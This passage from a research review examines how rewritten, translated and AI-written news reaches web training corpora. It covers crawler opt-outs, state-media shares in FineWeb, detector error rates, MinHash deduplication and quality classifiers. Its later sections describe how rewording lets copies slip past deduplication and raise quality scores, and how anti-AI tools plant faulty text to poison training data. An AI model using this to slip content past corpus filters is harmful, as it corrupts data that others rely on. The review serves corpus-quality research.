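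Of the 486 reputable sites that refused both crawler names, 230 also barred both in robots.txt, compared with only one of the 56 misinformation sites that refused both. The test did not include CCBot, so the real gap in what Common Crawl can fetch may be narrower than 48.3% versus 3.1%.

Neither study specifically sampled content farms. A farm that accurately rewrites other outlets' stories might not count as a misinformation site, and its crawler rules could differ from those of the sites sampled.

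### What reached the corpus

Robots.txt files record what publishers ask of crawlers. To see what reached a corpus, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart, FineWeb-2, for pages from state media, which they define as outlets that a government owns, operates or heavily influences. This category is wider than state-coordinated media and includes public broadcasters such as the BBC. They grouped the seven independence ratings in the State Media Monitor database into "controlled" and "independent". The resulting dataset, WorldStateMedia, has 118 million articles.

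In English FineWeb, controlled outlets supplied 39% of state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Their share rose mostly because pages from independent state media fell from about 22 in every 10,000 English pages to about one, while pages from controlled outlets rose from about 14 to about 18. Together, the two kinds of state media fell from 0.36% of all pages to 0.19%.

The controlled share rose in two stages, for different reasons. In 2016, the number of controlled pages more than doubled while independent pages held steady. In the latest rise, independent pages fell several-fold while controlled pages changed far less, which Li and colleagues attribute to publishers opting out of crawls. They date this rise to late 2024, but in their crawl-by-crawl figures the controlled share had already risen from about 70% in the last crawl of 2023 to 81% in the first of 2024. That timing fits their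 explanation, because the share of reputable sites barring CCBot rose from 4.8% to 32.8% between September 2023 and January 2024.

Li and colleagues inferred the cause from page counts and did not report checking each outlet's robots.txt file. Their inference has some direct support, because the BBC appears on Common Crawl's public registry of publishers that have asked to opt out (Tobitt, 2026, *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*).

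The 93% also depends on which year's ratings are used. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 ratings to every year. In 2025 State Media Monitor moved the US Agency for Global Media, the federal body behind Voice of America and Radio Free Asia, from independent to controlled. This change matters because the United States supplies more English state-media pages than any other country. Its controlled outlets account for about 9.2 million pages in the dataset, compared with Russia's 8.3 million. With the 2022 ratings, the controlled share still rises from 33%, but to 82% instead of 93%, so 11 points of the 2025 figure come from changed labels. The "controlled" label also describes who has power over the newsroom, and many articles from controlled outlets are accurate.

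State media make up far more of the text in some smaller languages. They supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2 and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones. Government-controlled outlets account for nearly 60% of those state media pages in each language, so roughly one Uyghur page in ten comes from a controlled outlet. State media also supply 7.7% of the pages in Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, but all of those pages come from independent outlets.

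This audit does not cover private news outlets, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti provide rough evidence about them. They found that the share of FineWeb tokens from outlets with highly factual reporting fell from 0.46% in 2020 to 0.26% in 2025, though they did not test whether crawler rules caused the drop. The usual quality scores do not reveal such a loss. The share of FineWeb tokens that scored high enough for FineWeb-Edu rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since.

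Both sets of measurements end in 2025, and publishers have kept opting out of crawling since then. In April 2026, a group of 20 publishers, including CNN, NBC and USA Today, opted out of Common Crawl, according to Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026).

### Old crawls, licenses and copies

Pages from a publisher that bars crawlers today can remain in training data because developers still use older crawls. Baack found that developers typically combine the newest crawl with others going back years. Common Crawl's director, Skrenta (2025), wrote in *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply to critics, that the organization cannot edit its archive files after publication. When a publisher asks for removal, Common Crawl leaves the pages out of later crawls and hides them from its public search tools. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti estimate that over 20% of the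 FineWeb-Edu tokens collected before 2024 come from pages that their domains now bar Common Crawl from crawling.

Developers can apply current robots.txt rules to old crawls. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues applied the rules of January 2025 to FineWeb-Edu, which removed 8% of the tokens. The developers of the open model Apertus did the same, which cut their English data from 4.9 to 4.5 trillion tokens (*Apertus*, 2025).

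However, old crawls cannot contain new events. If the ferry story had run in 2019, the original could still be in Common Crawl's archive, whatever the newspaper's rules are now. If it ran in 2026 on a site that bars CCBot, and CCBot complied, Common Crawl would not have fetched the original. Any effect of opt-outs on a model's knowledge should therefore be strongest for events since 2023.

Licensing also weakens the link between public crawler rules and training data. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the Wall Street Journal, The Times, the Washington Post, Le Monde and others admit OpenAI's crawlers but explicitly bar its competitors', which they attribute to licensing agreements. These newspapers count toward the 60.0% of reputable sites that bar an AI crawler, even though one of the largest AI companies can read them. Open models built on Common Crawl get none of their new articles. How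 much licensed news is used for training, and how much only for retrieval, is not public. The News/Media Alliance, a trade group, argues in *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content* that the free archive makes licensing deals harder to sell.

Fan and colleagues showed that verbatim text from barred articles can also survive as copies on other sites. In the full FineWeb-Edu corpus, 0.354% of documents shared a run of 50 words with a page from the New York Times website. After the team removed every site that barred AI crawlers, 0.267% still did, a drop of about a quarter. The researchers read through the remaining matches and found that many were republished articles. Waight and colleagues found a similar pattern in Chinese, where most copies of state articles were on sites other than news sites.

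Fan and colleagues then trained three models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens. The first used the full corpus, and the second used only sites that allowed AI crawlers. The third also excluded 1,158 news publishers, whether or not they barred crawlers. The models' average scores on ten general benchmarks were 42.5, 42.8 and 42.6, respectively. Removing the news publishers also did not lower scores on questions about political claims or facts that change over time. Fan and colleagues think that republished articles and other sources made up for the missing news.

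The models may have been too weak to show a loss. They scored about 32% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing gets 25%, so they had probably learned little that appears only in newspapers. The questions about changing facts also came from edits to Wikipedia articles, which remained available. On questions deliberately altered to mislead, the model trained without the barred sites did noticeably worse than the one trained on everything. Fan and colleagues suggest that newspaper articles help a model resist false claims, but the barred sites also included many scientific and medical publishers.

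None of this measures rewritten copies, and a search for 50-word runs would miss nearly all of them. Rewrites of barred articles plausibly now reach corpora that the originals cannot, since content farms copy from major outlets and have less reason to block crawlers. Nobody appears to have tested this hypothesis. If it is right, a model could learn of an event only from the copies, and the corpus would contain no original to contradict any errors the rewriting added.

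## How well detectors recognise spun, translated and AI-written news

Keeping rewritten news out of a corpus requires detecting it, often without the original article for comparison. Most detectors look for traces of one production method, such as synonym swapping or translation. A detector's sensitivity is the share of target texts it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of other texts it flags by mistake. Many published rates come from tests on theses, scientific articles, encyclopedia entries or legal texts, and may not hold for news.

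### Spun text

Software that swaps words for synonyms breaks up fixed expressions. Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021), in *Tortured phrases*, collected examples from scientific articles, including "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence" and "flag to clamor" for "signal to noise". They searched the academic literature for 30 such phrases and found more matching articles in the computing journal *Microprocessors and Microsystems* than in any other journal. One paper in that journal, on nursing after heart valve replacement, contained a garbled description of a water-leak detector, apparently taken from an electronics website.

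A phrase list only finds spinning that produces a listed phrase, and some of the phrases, such as "enormous information", also have legitimate uses. The Problematic Paper Screener, a tool built on such lists, therefore relies on people to check each article it flags. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025) points out that the tool is also likely to flag articles that merely discuss the phrases. *Detection of tortured phrases in scientific literature* (2024) tested ways to find new phrases automatically. The most promising method found 87% of them, but 39% of what it flagged was legitimate wording. A list for news would be harder to write because some substitutions, such as "video games" for "basketball games", are wrong only in context.

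Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Machine-Paraphrased Plagiarism*, trained classifiers on about 200,000 whole paragraphs from Wikipedia, roughly half of which they had run through a program called SpinBot. The best classifier sorted 99.7% of new paragraphs correctly into original and spun when SpinBot had spun the text. With a second program, SpinnerChief, it got 71.6% right, where guessing would get about half. SpinnerChief's default setting changed fewer words than SpinBot did, which made the spinning harder to detect. But on a setting that changed about as many words as SpinBot, the classifier still got only 67% to 78% right, depending on the type of text. It had apparently learned patterns specific to SpinBot more than general signs of spinning.

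People did no better. Readers who knew that some of the excerpts were spun averaged 78.4% for SpinBot and 65.6% for SpinnerChief.

### Translated text

One way to detect machine translation is to translate the text again and see how much it changes. A translation program usually alters a sentence that a person wrote, but it changes little in a sentence it has already translated, because that sentence is already in the wording the program tends to produce. *Detecting Machine-Translated Text using Back Translation* (Nguyen-Son, Thao and colleagues, 2019) gives an example using an English sentence from the European Parliament. Translating the sentence into French and back changed its wording in seven places the first time, in one place the second time, and not at all the third time.

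Their detector translates a text into another language and back, measures how much of the wording survives, and uses that to classify the text. It correctly classified 75.0% of sentences in a test with equal numbers of human-written sentences and machine translations from French. For round-trip translations, its accuracy was 83.4%, compared with 66.7% for the best earlier method. The tests used single sentences, and the translations came from the 2019 version of Google Translate.

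Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen (2026) ran the most thorough test of current systems in *Human vs Machine Translation Detection*. They first asked GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to tell human translations from machine ones. On European Union legal texts in English, the three chatbots flagged 16% to 23% of the machine translations as machine-made, but also 26% to 32% of the human ones, which is worse than guessing.

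Small language models that the team trained for the task did better, especially on longer passages. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of human and machine texts they classified correctly, was 51% to 71% on single English sentences and 66% to 86% on passages of up to 300 tokens. The highest score was on medical texts, where one model caught 99% of the output of translation systems it had trained on and 93% of the output of unfamiliar ones. To score 86% overall, it must also have mislabelled about a quarter of the human translations as machine output.

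Better translations were harder for some detectors to find. Given a few labeled examples first, the chatbots flagged about 45% of the worst machine translations and 16% of the best. On longer passages, one of the trained models fell from 88% to 55%, while the other stayed above 80%.

*An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence that translation leaves general traces. It describes a classifier that recognized 90% of machine-translated English as translated, although it was trained without any machine translation. Such a classifier would also flag good human translations, including much legitimate foreign news.

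### Round-trip translation of news

Only one of these tests applied round-trip translation to news articles. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Real, Fake, or Manipulated?*, started with 8,000 New York Times articles and had Meta's Llama 3 make seven new versions of each:

- four round-trip translations, through Chinese, Russian, Spanish and French
- a paraphrase of the article
- a new article written from the headline alone
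- a "humanized" version of that new article, which the model had rewritten to sound more natural

Wang and colleagues trained their detector, HERO, to sort texts into these seven categories and an eighth for the human originals. They scored it by average precision, which is 100 if the detector ranks every text in a category above every text outside it. Random ranking would score about 12.5 if the eight categories were equal in size.

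| Test articles | Llama 3 made the versions | Other models made the versions |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 98 | 42 to 77 |
| Guardian, BBC, USA Today and Washington Post | 64 | 38 to 55 |

HERO scored almost perfectly on the newspaper and rewriting model it was trained on, but lost about a third of its score on other newspapers, even with the same model. When both the outlet and the model were new, as a corpus builder would normally find, it did well above chance but was far from dependable. At a threshold that allowed 5% false alarms, its detection rate averaged 39% across the four other outlets. Translated articles were among the easier categories to detect, though Wang and colleagues caution that round-trip translation may add noise that makes these articles easier to detect than ordinary translations.

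Language models wrote all the paraphrases in this test, so it cannot show whether a detector can tell a round-trip-translated story from one that a person reworded by hand. Nobody appears to have tested that; Nguyen-Son and colleagues compared round-trip translations only with original human sentences. The gap matters because some content farms employ people to rewrite articles, and a detector that looks for traces of software would probably class their work with original reporting.

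### AI-written text

AI-text detectors work in two main ways. Some, such as Pangram Labs' models, are trained on labeled examples of human and AI writing. Others, such as Binoculars, use a pair of language models to measure how predictable the wording is, since AI text tends to be more predictable.

Visokay and colleagues tested five detectors before making their estimate for the whole web. They set the four open detectors to a 1% false-alarm rate on benchmark texts, but on web pages from before 2022, the open Pangram model's rate was 4.5% for English-only pages and 28.5% for bilingual ones. The false alarms clustered on particular websites, which suggests that page templates set off the detector. Pangram's commercial detector flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from the same period.

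Benchmarks can exaggerate sensitivity too. The open Pangram model caught 90% of fully AI-written English texts across all the test sets, but only 73% after the team left out the set that resembled the model's training data. Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMTrace* that many test sets rely on outdated models, cover mostly English and leave out texts that a person and a language model wrote together. Detectors disagree widely about such texts. In one set that Visokay and colleagues used, the open Pangram model flagged 94% of them and Binoculars flagged 34%.

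For news, the best evidence on false alarms comes from Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. They ran Pangram's commercial detector on 5,029 opinion articles from three national newspapers, all published before December 2022, when almost no journalist could have used ChatGPT. It flagged five, or 0.1%. They also compared Pangram with a rival product, GPTZero, on 1,000 news articles. GPTZero gave the same label to 98.4% of the articles that Pangram labelled human, but to only 78.4% of those Pangram labelled AI-generated. Max Spero, who runs Pangram Labs, co-wrote the paper.

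These tools do not reliably identify translated text. Cabanac and colleagues translated 50 English abstracts into Chinese and back, then scored them with a detector built for GPT-2, an early language model. On the detector's scale from 0 to 1, none of the originals scored 0.9 or higher. Of the round-trip versions, 20% did, but more than half scored below 0.1. Russell and colleagues machine-translated 300 newspaper articles from English into 12 languages and found that translation usually did not change whether Pangram classified an article as human-written or AI-written. The classification stayed the same for 83.2% of the translations, and most of the changes were AI-written articles that were classified as human-written after translation.

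### Matching against a known original

Plagiarism checkers compare a text with an index of earlier documents. A match identifies the source, and it works the same way whether a person or a program did the copying. Wahle and colleagues tested two of them, Turnitin and PlagScan, on passages copied from Wikipedia:

| Version of the passages | Text matched by Turnitin | Text matched by PlagScan |
|---|---|---|
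| Unaltered | 98.7% | 65.0% |
| SpinnerChief, default setting | 74.5% | 19.1% |
| SpinnerChief, more words changed | 50.1% | 3.1% |
| SpinBot | 30.2% | 0.5% |

Both checkers look for identical wording, as did the five-word test in the audit of Chinese state media, so they find fewer matches as more words change. They also need a copy of the original text. When Wahle and colleagues submitted unaltered passages from student theses, Turnitin matched only 5.4% of the text, apparently because it indexes few theses. A corpus builder has the same problem detecting rewrites of a newspaper's articles if the newspaper bars crawlers and the builder therefore lacks the originals.

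### Rare targets and false alarms

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if its target is rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 pages are spun and a detector has 90% sensitivity and a 2% false-alarm rate. It flags 90 of the 100 spun pages and 198 of the 9,900 others. Only 90 of the 288 flags are correct, a precision of 31%.

The table repeats this calculation with false-alarm rates that Russell, Visokay and their colleagues measured for AI-text detectors. It keeps the sensitivity at 90% and the share of target pages at 1%.

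| False-alarm rate | Where it comes from | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Commercial Pangram detector, older opinion articles | 10 | 90% |
| 2% | The example above | 198 | 31% |
| 4.5% | Open Pangram model, older English-only pages | 446 | 17% |
| 28.5% | Open Pangram model, older bilingual pages | 2,822 | 3% |

Whether 31% is good enough depends on the use. A corpus builder who deleted all 288 flagged pages would cut the spun share from 1% to 0.1% and lose 2% of the good pages, which may be acceptable. But a researcher who trained a model on the flagged pages to study the effect of spun text would mostly be measuring the effect of ordinary pages.

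False alarms also distort estimates of how common the target is. The flagged share is made up of correct flags and false ones:

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × false-alarm rate

Solving for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

If the same detector flags 6% of a corpus, the true share is about (0.06 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or 4.5%. This estimate is accurate only if the error rates are. If the false-alarm rate on this corpus were 4%, the true share would be 2.3%, and if it were above 6%, the formula would give a negative number. If the false-alarm rate were 2% but the sensitivity only 70%, the true share would be 5.9%. The estimate that about one web page in four contains AI text comes from a more elaborate version of this correction.

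### Judging whole sites

A detector can make fewer mistakes if it classifies a website from several pages. Detectors work best on clean prose, but web pages are full of markup and come in many genres. *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (2025) therefore proposes running a detector on several prose-like pages from a site and classifying the site from all the results. *DeGenTWeb* (2026) used site-level classification to study a broad cross-section of the web.

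The gain would be very large if a detector's errors were independent. With a 2% false-alarm rate and a rule that a site counts as AI-written if at least five of ten pages are flagged, fewer than one human-written site in a million would be wrongly labelled. But errors cluster, as Visokay and colleagues found. A template that sets off the detector on one page will probably do so on the other nine.

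NewsGuard deals with such errors by having analysts check the sites that Pangram's software flags. Its criteria also cover disclosure and presentation, which a text detector cannot judge. NewsGuard continuously updates the resulting list, which advertisers can load into their ad-buying systems to avoid paying for space on these sites.

Human review makes low precision tolerable, since analysts in the example above would read only 288 pages instead of 10,000. It does not improve sensitivity, because the analysts never see a farm that the software missed. NewsGuard's announcement gives no error rates for the combined system.

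### AI-written articles in ordinary newspapers

AI authorship alone is a poor sign of a content farm. In Russell and colleagues' audit of American newspapers, the detector Pangram labeled 5.2% of the articles AI-generated and another 3.9% a mixture of human and AI writing. Pangram's false-alarm rate is near 0.1%, so very few of these labels should be mistakes.

The combined rate was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. It also varied by subject and owner. Advance Publications, which owns several well-known regional news sites, used AI for 81% of its weather articles and disclosed AI use for weather reports. At the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, 4.6% of opinion pieces and 0.7% of other articles showed AI use. Many of the flagged opinion pieces were by prominent guests, including senators and Nobel laureates.

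One newspaper in the sample, the *Argonaut*, did look like a content farm. Pangram labeled all of its articles AI-generated, and the researchers found no trace of its supposed staff. A filter that deleted every AI-written article would remove the *Argonaut*, but it would also remove the weather reports and the senators' essays.

Disclosure does not separate the two groups very well either. Russell and colleagues read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven disclosed using AI. NewsGuard's requirement that AI produce a substantial portion of a site's content probably does more to keep ordinary newspapers off its list.

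### How a text was made and whether it is true

An AI label is some evidence that an article contains errors. Russell and colleagues checked 100 articles that Pangram labelled AI-generated and 100 that it labelled human-written, and found at least one hallucinated claim in 41% of the AI-labelled articles and 5% of the human-labelled ones. Typical errors were invented quotations, incorrect statistics and wrong dates. The samples are small, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

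Deleting the AI-generated articles would still leave most of the errors, because human-written articles are so much more common. If those rates held for the whole collection, 1,000 newspaper articles would include about 52 AI-generated ones, 21 of them with errors, and 909 human-written ones, 45 of them with errors. The other 39 are mixed, and the researchers did not check them. Deletion would remove 21 articles with errors and 31 without, but leave the 45 human-written articles with errors. On a site where AI writes nearly everything, it would remove a much larger share of the errors.

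Finding factual errors requires checking each claim against a reliable source, which none of the detectors does. Mohamed and colleagues could do it because they had the original BBC articles. In the ferry example, a perfect detector of machine translation would flag the Spanish version, even though every name and number in it is right, and would pass the original report even if the inspector's office had misstated the fine.

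## Whether deduplication and quality classifiers remove rewritten news

Corpus-building pipelines usually have no step aimed at rewritten news, but deduplication and quality classifiers could remove some of it. Deduplication catches close copies but misses most reworded ones. Quality classifiers respond to style and subject far more than to accuracy, so a fluent rewrite can pass both filters.

### How MinHash compares two pages

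With the settings that Penedo and colleagues chose for FineWeb, MinHash works as follows:

1. Software splits each page into every run of five consecutive words.
2. A hash function turns each run into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same run. The software keeps only the smallest number on the page. It repeats this with 112 different hash functions, which gives each page a signature of 112 numbers.
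3. The software divides the signature into 14 bands of eight numbers. Two pages match if all eight numbers agree in at least one band.
4. Matching pages form a group, and the software keeps one page from each group.

To see why this works, take all the distinct runs that appear on either page. Each is equally likely to get the smallest number, and the two pages agree on that number only if the run appears on both. The chance that they agree for one hash function is therefore their overlap, s, which is the number of shared runs divided by the number of distinct runs on the two pages together. All eight numbers in a band agree with probability s⁸, so the chance of a match in at least one of the 14 bands is:

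P(match) = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

This comes to 92% at an overlap of 0.8, but only 5% at 0.5 and 0.09% at 0.3.

A 500-word article has 496 overlapping five-word runs. Changing one word alters up to five of them, so the overlap between the original and the rewrite falls quickly. If a rewriter changes k words, each at least five words from the next, the two versions share 496 − 5k runs out of 496 + 5k distinct runs in total.

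| Words changed out of 500 | Overlap | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.80 | 92% |
| 14 | 0.75 | 78% |
| 33 | 0.50 | 5% |
| 53 | 0.30 | 0.1% |

A rewriter who changes about one word in ten therefore avoids deduplication almost every time. In the ferry example, the round-trip translation shares nine of 34 distinct runs with the original, an overlap of 0.26, and would match about once in 3,000 cases. The spun version has a less than one in a billion chance of matching, and the language model's rewrite shares no runs with the original.

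Grouping can still bring together versions that don't match each other directly. Suppose one site changes 11 words of a 500-word story, and a second site copies that version and changes 11 other words. The original and the second site's version would match directly only 32% of the time. But each has a 92% chance of matching the first site's version, and if both do, FineWeb's software puts all three in one group. This helps when each site makes small changes to the previous copy, but not when 50 sites each reword the original heavily.

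Newer pipelines still rely on similar comparisons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a process that runs MinHash and then compares the wording of each candidate pair more closely. The second step removes false matches, but it cannot find a rewrite that MinHash missed, because it only checks the pairs MinHash supplies.

A different rule works better on light rewording. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe a model for 34 European languages. Their software marks a paragraph as a duplicate if more than half of its five-word runs have already appeared in the data, and it deletes documents that consist mostly of such paragraphs. An article could have nearly one word in ten changed and still count as a duplicate. The round-trip ferry story would not, since only nine of its 23 runs appear in the original. The team did not use the method on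 English because there was too much text, and relied instead on the original corpus builders' deduplication.

### Copies that builders keep on purpose

Even verbatim copies often survive, because removing all of them can make a corpus worse. Penedo and colleagues first applied MinHash across all 96 crawls, starting with the newest and deleting pages in older crawls that matched pages in newer ones. This removed up to 90% of the text in the oldest crawls, yet a model trained on the result did little better than one trained on data that had not been deduplicated.

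To find out why, they trained one model on the pages that the process had kept from a 2013 crawl and another on the pages it had deleted, after removing duplicates among the deleted pages. The model trained on the deleted pages did better. The kept pages, which had no match in any later crawl, contained more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords.

Penedo and colleagues therefore deduplicated each crawl separately. If a news agency's story appears on one site in a January crawl and on another in a March crawl, FineWeb keeps both copies. *ManufactuBERT* (2025), which describes a language model for the manufacturing industry, notes that FineWeb still contains many duplicates for this reason.

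Other dataset builders remove copies across all crawls and then put some repetition back. *FineWeb2* (2025), the paper on FineWeb's multilingual counterpart, calls this "rehydration". Documents that originally had more copies appear more often in the training data. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *GAPERON*, adopted the scheme for the English data of their French-English models, after deduplication had removed 80% of that data. A wire story that many sites reprinted word for word could count several times in training, although wide reprinting is weak evidence that a story is true.

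### Matching by meaning

Embedding-based deduplication compares documents by meaning instead of wording. An embedding model turns each document into a list of numbers, and documents with similar meanings get similar lists.

Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues (2022) ran the best test of this approach on news in *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale*. They assembled articles from the front pages of 973 American newspapers on four days in 1930, 1955 and 1974. Student reviewers grouped the articles that came from the same source text, even when local editors had cut them heavily. On average, two reprints of the same story overlapped by only 0.23, measured in five-word runs, largely because of cuts and scanning errors. Copies on today's web have no scanning errors, so they probably overlap more.

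Silcock and colleagues scored each method by how closely its groups matched the reviewers' groups, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. MinHash scored 73.7. An embedding model they trained on reprinted news scored 91.5, but a general-purpose one scored 70.

They then ran the trained embedding model on RealNews, a subset of C4 with about 13 million news articles. It placed 902,019 of them, about 7%, in groups of apparent duplicates, while hashing found 81,994. The comparison is somewhat unfair to hashing, which the team had set to require 80% overlap in ten-word runs after looser settings produced too many false matches. In a sample of 50 groups that only the embedding model had found, 20% were wrong, and many of those were updated versions of a story.

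The 7% figure is still the closest thing to a count of copied news in an open English corpus. It covers reprints and lightly edited copies, including licensed ones, as well as the originals where C4 contains them. The embedding model was trained on reprints with cuts and scanning errors, so these results do not show how well it would recognize a round-trip translation or a chatbot's rewrite.

Some corpus builders now use embeddings in a second deduplication step. *ManufactuBERT* used SemDeDup, which clusters documents by their embeddings and deletes any document that is too close to another in its cluster. Together, MinHash and SemDeDup removed about 80% of the documents. *DecomposeRL* (2026) added a similar step for a collection of short factual claims because MinHash failed to identify paraphrases.

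It is difficult to decide how similar two documents must be before one should be deleted. According to *CuraWeb* (2026), existing methods typically delete documents above a fixed similarity, such as 0.95 out of a maximum of 1, which removes too many useful pages near the cutoff. *CuraWeb* instead uses a weighted vote for similarities between 0.90 and 1.

For news, a looser cutoff could remove independent reporting. Suppose a second journalist interviews Inspector Fielding about the ferry fine. The new article would contain the same name, sum and rafts as a chatbot's rewrite, and it could be just as close to the original in meaning. Deleting it would remove the only independent confirmation of the story from the corpus. Similarly, if an updated story corrects an error in the first version, the software might keep the first version.

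Computing time is a smaller obstacle than it once was. Silcock and colleagues needed 8.6 hours on a single graphics processor (GPU) to embed 10 million articles. At that rate, the 12.8 billion documents left in Dolma 3 after the removal of exact copies would take about 11,000 GPU-hours, plus the time to compare them. Penedo and colleagues used 6,000 GPU-hours on much faster GPUs to score FineWeb for educational value.

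### How builders train quality classifiers

OpenAI trained the filter for GPT-3, its 2020 language model, to distinguish ordinary Common Crawl pages from reference collections of Wikipedia articles, books, and web pages that had been popular on Reddit.

DCLM's classifier also compares ordinary web pages with preferred text, but its builders chose different examples. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), the preferred text comes from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and answers, and "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. *DataComp-LM* reports that each forum post needed at least three comments, and that the best comment needed a score of at least five from readers' votes. A high classifier score therefore means that a page resembles a popular or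 machine-written explanation.

To build FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3 70B score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for their value in teaching up to about middle-school level. The instructions gave points for relevance to school subjects, coherence and clear writing, but did not mention accuracy. They then trained a small classifier to predict these scores, ran it on all of FineWeb and kept pages that scored at least 3.

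These definitions of quality differ a good deal in practice. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) compared a DCLM-based classifier with FineWeb-Edu's on one crawl. It listed the thousand domains that supplied the most high-quality pages according to each classifier, and only 368 domains were on both lists. It then combined several classifiers to keep more pages, which also gives a rewritten article more than one chance to pass.

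Ordinary news may score poorly on both classifiers, since a report about a ferry fine, for example, is neither school material nor an answer to a question. If it does, the classifiers reduce the amount of rewritten news in a corpus. But if they remove original reporting at the same rate, rewritten articles make up the same share of the remaining news as before.

### Quality scores and accuracy

*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) reports the most direct test of whether a quality filter favors accurate news. The study used a version of the GPT-3 filter, rebuilt from its published description, to score about 9,900 articles from outlets rated high for factual reporting and 7,700 from outlets rated low. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.085). With samples this large, that p-value implies that the two groups' pass rates differed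 by at most about two percentage points at any cutoff.

The ratings apply to whole outlets, so some articles from the low-rated group were probably accurate, and neither group was a sample of content farms. Even so, a filter that strongly favored accurate reporting should have produced a larger gap.

Subject and length affected the score much more. In a separate analysis of opinion pieces from high school newspapers, Gururangan and colleagues expressed the score as the percentage probability that a piece was high quality. Pieces entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food, and doubling a piece's length added nine points. A rewritten article normally keeps the original's subject and often its length, so it would probably get a similar score.

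Nobody appears to have repeated this test with the classifiers behind FineWeb-Edu or DCLM. Godey and colleagues tried to include accuracy when they trained their own classifier. They had Llama 3.1 70B label 500,000 English and French documents as low, medium or high quality. The first of six criteria was "factual reliability and use of credible sources", and the others included clarity, grammar and depth. The small classifier trained on these labels had an F1 score, a combined measure of missed and false labels, of 75%.

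That score measures agreement with Llama's labels, which nobody had checked against the facts. A language model that rates a page from its text alone may detect a claim that contradicts what it learned in training, but it can't verify a new claim.

### Quality scores and style

Rewording a page can raise its quality score without adding any information. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) instructed Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B to rephrase 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, keeping the information and changing only the presentation. They then scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two classifiers from the Nemotron-CC project.

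| Classifier | Average score, original | Average score, rephrased | Pages that failed before and passed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| Nemotron-CC, Mixtral version | 1.17 | 1.60 | Over 7% |
| Nemotron-CC, Nemotron version | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The last column uses a passing score of 3. The 6% comes from the body of the paper, while the abstract gives about 7% for the same classifier. Either figure is large for a filter that normally keeps less than a tenth of FineWeb's text. In a separate comparison, the rephrased pages scored higher on average in all 26 subject areas.

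Part of the problem is the ratings these classifiers learn from. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had three people rate each of 100 pages by FineWeb-Edu's criteria, and the human scores averaged 0.77 points lower than a Llama model's. The sample consisted of pages whose scores changed most after rephrasing, so the average gap across all pages may be smaller.

A content farm could raise a clumsy article's score in the same way by having a chatbot tidy it up, and the rewrite might then pass a filter that the original would fail. Nobody has tested this with news, and rewriting in a news style may not raise scores as much as rewriting in the style of an encyclopedia. The researchers acknowledge that the automatic rephrasing must have introduced some inaccuracies, but the scores still went up.

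Spun text is different because its odd wording might let a perplexity filter catch some of it. Such a filter uses a small language model to measure how predictable each word is from the words before it, and discards documents with unusual results. In *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked at extreme examples that only a perplexity filter had flagged. Many seemed well formed but proved meaningless on closer reading, much like the "existence rafts" in the spun ferry story. The filter can't pick out false statements that are written fluently, because they lack this odd wording.

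### How much unwanted text survives

The closest thing to a newer version of the Gururangan test used deliberately incorrect text. Some opponents of AI run tools that generate text to waste crawlers' time or spoil training data. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected the output of one tool that mixes errors into fluent prose. One text reported a baseball game involving the "Fort Worth Astros", a team that does not exist. Three researchers checked 158 of the texts and found errors in 69.6% and invented facts in 41.8%.

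Zhang and colleagues then ran this material and several comparison texts through reconstructions of three filtering pipelines. The table shows the share of each that survived. The nonsense text came from a simple program that imitates word patterns in real web text.

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately faulty text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Computer-generated nonsense | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
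| Raw Common Crawl pages, all languages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Pages already in FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |

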